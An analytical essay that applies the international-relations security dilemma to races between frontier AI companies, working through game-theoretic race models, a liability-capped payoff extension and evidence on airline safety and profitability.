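# Whether the security dilemma between states also describes competition between AI companies

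## What the security dilemma says and what it assumes

In international relations theory, a security dilemma arises when steps one party takes to be safe make others less safe, so that all end up worse off although none wanted conflict. Political scientists use the concept to explain why states that want nothing from one another may still arm, form hostile alliances and sometimes fight. Commentators now also apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI), including to the few companies that train the most capable models. These companies keep building a technology they warn is dangerous, and a security dilemma would explain why. But they are subject to national law, sell to customers and can go bankrupt, so it is an open question how much of a theory about states applies to them.

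John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), when the world was newly divided between two atomic powers, but he thought the problem was much older than atomic weapons. Groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the rest less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders", so his wording doesn't confine the idea to states. It does require the groups to be "ultimate units of political life", which companies, at least on paper, are not.

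The version that most scholars now use comes from Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis defined the dilemma by its mechanism: many of the means by which a state tries to make itself more secure reduce the security of others. One of his examples is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that could do that could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans, for their part, saw their colonies and trade as hostages that Britain could seize in any quarrel. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German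 navy really was an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked how their own looked from the other shore. (So even the textbook case is not a pure one.)

### What has to be true for the dilemma to arise

The security dilemma starts from anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules or promises, not chaos. Jervis describes two problems that result. First, cooperation that would benefit every state if all took part may ruin a state that cooperates alone. Second, leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind themselves or their successors, because people change their minds and new leaders come to power. This second problem is an example of a commitment problem, in which parties cannot make promises that others can trust them to keep when doing so hurts their interests.

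The security dilemma also assumes that survival, or something close to it, is at stake. Jervis thought its strongest driver was the fear of being exploited by a rival who does not hold back when you do. How bad that outcome is depends on how easily a party can die. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". States usually survive their mistakes, so they can wait to see what a rival does before they respond. A starving hunter cannot wait, and will grab the nearest rabbit even if he trusts his companions and would rather have venison. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got there first. It is hard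 to say whether the dilemma applies to AI companies without also judging how bad it would be to come second.

The security dilemma also depends on uncertainty about intentions. Weapons alone do not produce it. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, because neither feared the other. When states do doubt each other, people tend to make the doubt worse by assuming that their own harmlessness is obvious. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it was revealing its own aggressive intentions. Someone who reasons like this will take another state's fear as proof of its hostility. Jervis also warns of the opposite error. In the 1930s the British, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

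The security dilemma assumes that the measures a state takes to protect itself also threaten others. Individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening their neighbours, for example by barring the windows or moving to a safer area, but a state's fleets and missiles do threaten other states. It is less clear whether an AI company threatens its rivals by building a more capable model. The model may take a rival's customers, but that is ordinary competition, and it becomes a threat in Jervis's sense only if the rival could lose its safety or its existence.

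An advantage to moving first makes the security dilemma worse, although a milder dilemma can exist without it. If the side that strikes first wins, each side has a reason to strike when it suspects that its rival is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. Jervis compares this to a policeman in a dark alley, facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon. In 1914 the continental armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after they had acted. The equivalent belief about AI concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better systems, which then do that research faster. On this view, a company slightly ahead could use the process to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals and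 keep them from catching up. This belief could make companies rush whether or not it is true.

### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

States always live under anarchy and yet do not always race. Jervis explains the difference with two variables.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If fifty cents is enough, a rival's extra dollar leads to fifty cents in response, then at most twenty-five cents from the rival, and the race dies down. If it takes a dollar and a half, each response is larger than the increase that provoked it, and spending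 keeps growing. The second question is whether, with the forces already in place, it is better to strike first or to absorb the rival's attack. The answer matters most in a crisis.

The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land, so building one causes little alarm. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at, and Jervis concedes that anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, made possible Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. Jervis still thinks some cases are clear, and his best example is the missile-carrying submarine of the 1970s. Its missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and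 were unsuited to hunting other submarines. If both superpowers cared only about being able to retaliate, each could build as many of these submarines as it liked and the other would not need to respond. When the distinction holds, a peaceful state can protect itself without threatening others, an aggressor reveals itself by what it buys, and a treaty can ban the weapons that are useful for attack.

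The variables combine to give four worlds. In the worst, which Jervis calls "doubly dangerous", offence has the advantage and nobody can distinguish it from defence, so even states that want only to keep what they have buy the weapons of an aggressor and are tempted to use them early. Europe before 1914 comes close to this, though no historical case fits completely. If defence has the advantage but looks like offence, the dilemma exists in a weaker form, and most periods of history resemble this. If offence has the advantage but is recognisable, there is no dilemma in the strict sense. Aggression may be easy, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and will get some warning. If defence has the advantage and is recognisable, the world is "doubly stable". Jervis thought Europe would have been in this position in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood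 the technology they already had.

Scholars disagree about whether the dilemma varies in severity. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), separates two arguments in Jervis. The first is that the dilemma explains how states with compatible goals end up competing and at war, and the second is that its severity depends on the two variables. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects the second argument. He holds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. This dispute matters for companies because, unlike states, they are subject to a higher legal authority. If anarchy alone sustains the dilemma, that authority should remove much of it. If Jervis is right, the severity of a contest between companies could also depend on the technology.

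Whether states can tell offence from defence is the easier of the two variables to apply to AI companies. A single training run produces a model that can help with safety research, win customers and assist in building its successor, and a rival cannot tell from outside which of these the company cared about most. The other variable, whether offence beats defence, has no obvious meaning here until someone specifies what one AI company could take from another.

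### Four things that resemble a security dilemma

People often treat the security dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma as the same thing. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to restrain itself, and defection if it does not. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap the stag, but get nothing if one of them runs off after a rabbit. The two games differ only at the top of each player's ranking:

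- Stag hunt: both hold back, then I alone defect, then both defect, then I alone hold back.
- Prisoner's dilemma: I alone defect, then both hold back, then both defect, then I alone hold back.

Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that nearly gives such a ranking. It concerned a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it gained a considerable defensive advantage. If both Britain and Russia built, Britain had spent a good deal of money to be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain was much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, and which game Britain was in depends on how it would have ranked that outcome. The game was a stag hunt if Britain preferred that outcome to building alone, and a prisoner's dilemma if Britain preferred building alone but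 still thought it better for neither side to build than for both to.

The security dilemma can occur whether the two sides rank outcomes as in a stag hunt or as in a prisoner's dilemma, because it concerns how one side's protective measures affect others. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't require fear. Two petrol stations can be in one if each cuts prices to win customers, although both would earn more if neither did. In a stag hunt, seeing what the other side is doing may be enough for both to cooperate. Jervis recommends inspection for this purpose, or breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player who trusts the other completely will still defect, so something has to change the payoffs. Indefinite repetition or a penalty can do this.

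A contest may also look like a security dilemma when one of the parties wants more than safety. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, calls such states greedy. The standard prescription is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's own military advantages and showing resolve. These measures are risky against an insecure state because they may frighten it into arming further. The right response therefore depends on which kind of state one faces. Jervis presumes that states want security, but companies should surely be presumed greedy, since investors fund them to grow and a company content with its present position would be unusual.

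The public behaviour of AI companies fits both readings. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI laboratories asking for outside help to slow down, as one would expect of companies stuck in a race they dislike. In the same article, Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, pointed out in reply that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states. An audit that applies to every company is a form of inspection, and a company that raced only because it could not trust its rivals ought to welcome it. The lobbying doesn't prove greed, since a bill may be badly drafted or bind only some competitors, but it counts against the idea that fear is the only motive.

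A patent race also differs from a security dilemma, because the firms are competing for a prize and need not feel endangered. Several firms pursue one invention, and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to it. The losers lose the money they spent and move on to something else. The size of the prize and the rule that only one firm can have it may lead firms to hurry, duplicate each other's work and cut corners. Since fear doesn't drive the race, reassurance would achieve nothing. The natural remedy is to change the prize, for instance by making the winner license the invention to the others.

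The last of the four, a race to the bottom, is probably what people most often have in mind when they worry about AI companies. In this kind of competition, each firm lowers a standard because its rivals do or might. It is especially harmful when the damage falls on outsiders. For example, two chemical works that discharge into the same river don't threaten each other, and neither would gain by knowing the other's intentions better. The people downstream bear the damage, though they have no part in the competition. In a security dilemma the players are themselves the victims, which gives them a reason to look for a way out together. Firms in a race to the bottom may be comfortable where they are, and an agreement between them may well benefit them while harming the public. The usual remedies, liability for the harm or an enforced common standard, come from outside.

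A race between AI companies could be very dangerous without being a security dilemma. A company might release a poorly tested model to win customers, and the model might then help a criminal attack a hospital, even if no company feared for its survival. A government that misjudges why companies are racing can do harm in either case. If it offers trust and dialogue to companies that only want market share, they will race more. Threatening a company that fears being overtaken, on the other hand, may only lead it to hide what it is doing.

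### States as firms, and firms as states

Applying this theory to companies is less of a stretch than it seems, because Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), one of the most influential books in the field, modelled states on firms in a market. Economists can explain much about a market without knowing the character of each firm, and Waltz wanted to explain international politics the same way, from the position of states under anarchy. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, quotes Waltz's remark that "states, especially big ones, are like major corporations". Many readers have supposed that Waltz was thinking of Hobbes's state of nature, where people live without a sovereign and are always ready to fight. Tong argues that they picked the wrong analogy, and notes the objection that a state of war describes international politics only when the whole system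 has broken down, as in the world wars.

Waltz based his theory of states partly on an analogy with companies. This is a reason to take its application to AI companies seriously, but it isn't evidence that companies behave like states, because Waltz built the resemblance into the theory.

Waltz also described the limits of his comparison between states and firms. Governments restrict how firms may compete, and his examples included food and drug standards, antitrust law and laws against shooting a competitor. International politics comes much closer to having no such restrictions. Insecure states must also attend to relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with its rival. Few states die, while many firms do, and Waltz would sooner have bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to survive another century than on companies like Ford and IBM. The law therefore makes competition between AI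 companies milder than competition between states, but a company has more reason than a state to fear that falling behind will destroy it.

### The companies

A frontier company trains some of the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent Alphabet, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google and Meta could survive coming second in AI because they have enormous advertising businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell besides their models, which puts them closer to the position of Jervis's hungry hunter.

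AI companies are often described in terms used for states. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes leading AI companies as "rivaling the influence of nation-states". But even a very influential company is not sovereign, and a court can still order it to stop. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and concludes that only money and physical limits constrain either. He presumably means that no rules about AI itself constrain them, since the companies obey contract and tax law like any other business.

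Other writers emphasize commerce. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, predicts that commercial incentives will significantly affect how AI capabilities develop and spread. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* quotes an unnamed scholar who says that "commercial and market forces" outside the control of states drive the "AI security dilemma". Private competition may well feed a rivalry between governments in this way, but it does not follow that the companies are in a security dilemma with one another. If market forces drive the companies, a patent race or a race to the bottom may describe their competition better.

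The table lists each assumption with the feature of AI companies that bears on it. It covers the five conditions above and a sixth, drawn from Glaser's distinction, that the parties want only safety.

| Assumption | What seems to satisfy or break it | Question for the cases |
|---|---|---|
| No authority stands above the players | Courts and legislatures stand above every company, but Ferguson finds no meaningful regulation of the race | Can one country's law end a race that includes companies abroad? |
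| Survival is at stake | Companies die more often than states, but their staff and owners live on, and some have other businesses | Does coming second destroy a company or only cost it revenue? |
| Each is unsure what the others intend | Companies call for a slowdown while, as Bores objects in Axios, lobbying against audits | Do public promises, or staff who move between companies, reduce the doubt? |
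| Protective measures threaten others | The same model serves safety research, sales and the building of its successor | Does a rival's stronger model endanger a company, or only its market share? |
| Moving first brings an advantage | Recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a decisive one, while imitation might erase it | How long does a lead last? |
| The players want only safety | Investors expect growth, and CNAS expects commercial incentives to shape the technology | Would a company slow down if it could be sure that its rivals would too? |

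## Three models of a race between AI companies

Even if a company were sure that its rivals would slow down, its decision to do the same would depend on what it stood to gain and lose either way. Three models from 2026 are attempts to specify those gains and losses. In all three, a disaster caused by any one company strikes all of them. This gives the companies a reason to hold back that ordinary competitors lack, and the models differ on when that reason is strong enough to make them do so.

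The forerunner of these models is *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that became a journal article in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ and enmity are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams with enmity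 1 instead know their own and each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, partly because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

### Speed, safety and the number of companies

The first of the newer models is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

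In the model, there is also a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI rather than gain, but races anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, that every firm would lose 10 in a disaster whether or not it took part, and that the winner gains 10 if all goes well. The expected loss from disaster is 2 for every firm. With two evenly matched firms, each has a 40% chance of a safe win, which is worth 4, so each expects a net gain of 2. With ten firms, the chance falls to 8%, worth 0.8, and each expects a net loss of 1.2. All ten would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of 2 and gives up the 0.8, so it stays in. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one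 that wins."

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the firms do not fear each other. The technology itself is dangerous, and each firm is tempted to defect because it wants to win the prize.

The critical number also affects what governments should do about resources such as computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the extra on safety, but above the critical number it makes disaster more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms.

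Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by binding itself to caution. If the commitment is credible, its rivals slow down too, presumably because a slower competitor is easier to keep up with, and all of the firms may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this that a firm may publicly ask for industry-wide rules because they would relieve the pressure on it, not necessarily out of public spirit. This explains why companies call for regulation while they race, but not why they would also lobby against audits that apply to everyone.

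How much one cautious company can achieve is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that would serve all three best, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace of that rule, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule. But when one of three laboratories slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than three times the stake that each keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller,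 they speed up. The finding that more firms make the race more dangerous is better supported. Gan gives each new laboratory its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed supply, and the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

Gan's model also separates two reasons why laboratories hurry. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, and for a little under half when it is 25%. These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that behavior. The model therefore shows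 how strong the contest would have to be to cause such a race, but does not measure how strong it is.

The main weakness of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is that each firm decides only once. Real companies watch one another and can change their decisions, so they can make their restraint depend on a rival's.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. They ask when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The model has four parts.

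- **Capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability, A₁ or A₂, is the total of its past speeds, and the higher of the two is the frontier.
- **Safety.** A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1.
- **Disaster.** While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, disaster can strike at a rate called the hazard, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
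- **Profit.** Until then, firm 1 earns exp(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment, and firm 2 earns the same with the capabilities swapped. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with α larger than β.

Now take two firms that are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), free of danger. With a discount rate r, all their future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times what they earn now. If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, the future is then worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

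r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits from racing, so the firms do better by pacing when the hazard λ is at least that large. If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

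For example, if g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, with time measured in years, racing makes profits grow by about 10% a year and pacing by about 5%. Both firms then earn more by pacing if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

This condition shows which outcome the two firms would pick if they could choose together. Their separate choices depend on equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone. Equilibrium has two cutoffs, and the lower one happens to be the same number as in this condition. If one firm breaks away from a pacing pair and races for good, it runs the same risk as if both were racing, because only the frontier matters for the danger. It also earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, because its rival is no further ahead than it would be there. So if the firms do better racing together than pacing together, pacing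 cannot last.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.15 in the example. It concerns a firm with a small lead, sitting on the threshold, whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader paces for a while, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up growth in its own profit at the rate (1 − g)α. That is worth doing only if the hazard is larger. A firm that is level with a racing rival is worse placed, because slowing down would cost it profit without reducing the danger at all. The rival would simply push the frontier up by itself. The two cutoffs produce three regions:

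| Effective hazard per year in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing. Level firms on the threshold cannot keep pacing for good |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing. Racing no matter what is no longer an equilibrium |

(These results are for strategies that depend only on where the firms and the threshold now stand, and not on how they got there.)

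The middle region resembles a stag hunt and is the closest thing in the model to a security dilemma. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because one company's progress harms its rival. In terms of the theory of states, the region widens as relative gains matter more.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms want to race, so there is no prisoner's dilemma and assurances about each other's intentions would change nothing. In the example, two firms facing a constant hazard of 4% a year would keep racing, with about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy. They note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. People outside the two companies might have very good reasons to want them to stop well before the companies themselves wanted to.

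Faster safety research helps in every region. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.01 and 0.03. But the speed of safety research is fixed in this model, whereas real companies decide how much to spend on it, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competition reduces that spending. The firms in this model also know where the threshold is. If capabilities start far above what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing even when pacing would be an equilibrium for firms closer to the threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

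### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm immediately sees what its rival has built, but real companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival responds. By then it has a lead that the rival cannot close by racing, because both firms are going at full speed.

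Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, a constant hazard of 6% a year allows a lag of about one year, and a hazard of 8% allows about three. With a longer lag, both firms would still be better off pacing, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns a stag hunt into something very like a prisoner's dilemma. Outside the middle region the lag makes no difference, because firms won't pace below the lower cutoff and can pace above the upper one, whatever the lag. The model assumes that a hidden capability poses no danger until the firm deploys it, but a company could lose control of a system that it uses only internally, so the lag probably does more harm in reality than in the model.

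Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research group METR. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses a safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use information to punish cheating, which makes cheating less tempting.

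More openness can still make a race worse. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm which stops cannot start again and that each firm suspects its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster strikes. At a middling level of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each would rather stop second. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is very fast. Even accurate monitoring could therefore fail if it were too slow.

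### When the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

The third model is much simpler. It comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, which responds to a common argument for racing: if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs behind that argument, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does, and rejects them, arguing that racing itself creates serious risks. The 2026 essay examines how large the risk has to be before the payoffs change.

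Let W be the value of winning the race, so that losing it is worth −W. Let D be the harm from a disaster and q the probability that whoever wins loses control of the AI and causes one. If nobody builds, nothing happens. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so winning and losing cancel out and only the expected harm remains. The payoffs to one side are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
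|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the other side builds, building is always better, by (1 − q)W. If the other side holds back, building is better only when (1 − q)W is more than qD, that is, when q is less than W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It reaches 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. The essay makes this argument in reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that restraint could not hold unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

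In the essay's table, the risk of a shared disaster can deter a player who expects its rival to hold back, but not one who expects the rival to build. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that such a risk deters no one, because it appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out when each decides on its timing. In the table, it cancels out only in the right-hand column, where the rival builds and qD appears in both cells.

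How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, because the threshold compares mutual restraint with building alone, and nobody loses the race in either case. It does determine how much trust a stag hunt requires. If D is nine times W and q is 20%, holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, that minimum would be 62%. This is Jervis's fear of exploitation expressed in numbers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They could do so even in a stag hunt, if they were sure enough that the rival would build.

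Some evidence suggests that the heads of AI companies rank the outcomes as players in a stag hunt do. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied "I think so". But such an answer carries little risk when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

The essay's weakest assumption is that the risk q is the same however many sides are building. The other two models suggest that competition raises it. A side that builds alone while its rival is safely paused can take its time, so its risk might be 5% even if the risk in a race would be 20%. The temptation to build alone depends on the lower figure, so with a threshold of 10%, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma despite the 20% risk in a race. The essay also assumes that the first superintelligent system decides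 everything, so the loser's AI doesn't matter. If the loser's badly controlled system could cause a disaster too, holding back would become more attractive at high levels of risk.

### From states to companies

The essay applies the same payoffs to Anthropic and OpenAI as to the United States and China, but companies' payoffs differ from those of states. The rest of this section extends the essay's model, and none of the works above reports this extension as a result.

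A company that loses the race loses a market, while a state might lose its independence, so the harm from losing, L, is likely to be smaller than W for most companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes a related point in the older model's terms, that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, for example because a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on. This is low enmity, and it makes the race milder. The threshold stays the same, but above it a company needs less confidence in its rivals to hold back.

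Limited liability works in the other direction. A company's owners can normally lose only what they have put into it. If its model caused damage worth many times the company's value, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest. For the owners, D is therefore at most what the company is worth, while W has no such limit. By contrast, a state that causes a disaster at home bears nearly all of the damage. The next table shows the effect of each change, with the value of winning set to 1 throughout.

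| | Cost of losing | Cost of a disaster | Prisoner's dilemma ends at | Trust needed if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 1 | 9 | 10% | 44% |
| A company that loses only a market | 0.2 | 9 | 10% | 32% |
| The same company with liability capped | 0.2 | 0.5 | 67% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the company does better by building, regardless of what its rival does, until the risk of disaster reaches two in three. At a risk of 20%, two such companies would prefer racing each other to a mutual pause, because each gains more from an even chance of winning than it expects to lose in a disaster. This puts them in the same position as the firms below the lower cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Trusting each other would not lead them to pause, and the losses fall on people who have no part in the decision. The change that makes the race worse therefore also makes it less like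 a security dilemma and more like a race to the bottom.

The cap affects some companies more than others. Google has other businesses to lose, so it has more reason to be careful. For a company without other businesses, coming second might wipe out the owners as completely as a disaster would. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its enmity would be close to 1. A company near bankruptcy has almost nothing to lose and might accept nearly any risk for a chance of winning.

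The effect of the liability cap also depends on the kind of disaster. Limited liability protects shareholders' homes and savings, but not their lives. If the disaster is human extinction, the people who run the company face the same D as everyone else, so the cap means little to them. It has the most effect on disasters that are enormous but survivable, such as an attack on a power grid or a banking system, where the company can fail while its owners keep their other assets. Even with extinction at stake, the people in charge may value winning more than a government official would. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author doubted that governments think this way, but allowed that the heads of AI laboratories might. Such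 a hope raises W, which raises the risk at which building alone stops being worthwhile.

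## Aircraft, medicines and cars: what competition did to safety

Most models of an AI race assume that competition makes companies less careful. In older industries it sometimes has and sometimes hasn't, and the differences between those cases help predict which AI dangers competition will reduce and which it will make worse.

In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and go for years without a crash. Customers did surprisingly little to bring airlines up to that standard.

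### Airlines before and after deregulation

Mainstream airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and they rarely mention safety in their advertising. In theory, they should compete on it. The transport economist Savage shows in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that two airlines would both earn more if one charged more for safer flights and the other sold riskier ones cheaply than if they offered the same safety and competed on price. Savage's main explanation for why this rarely happens is that passengers cannot see the difference. Crashes are so rare that a few years without one prove little, so an airline that spent more on safety could not charge for it. But it could save money at once by skimping on maintenance or training without anyone noticing, because the crash rate may not visibly rise for years.

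Airlines should be most tempted to cut spending on safety when money is short. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested this using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of a crash could not explain the low profit, and adjusted for flight length, foreign routes, experience and the improvement in safety over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4% lower. Applied to the 1981–86 average of 3.42 accidents per million departures, that difference would reduce the rate to 3.17.

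This estimate is imprecise, but the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes the link hard to explain by saying that some managers are simply good at both making money and looking after aircraft. The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. Reports of incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, showed the same pattern more clearly. For small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reports. Large airlines may differ because they find it easier to raise money, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety in the United States, watches them more closely.

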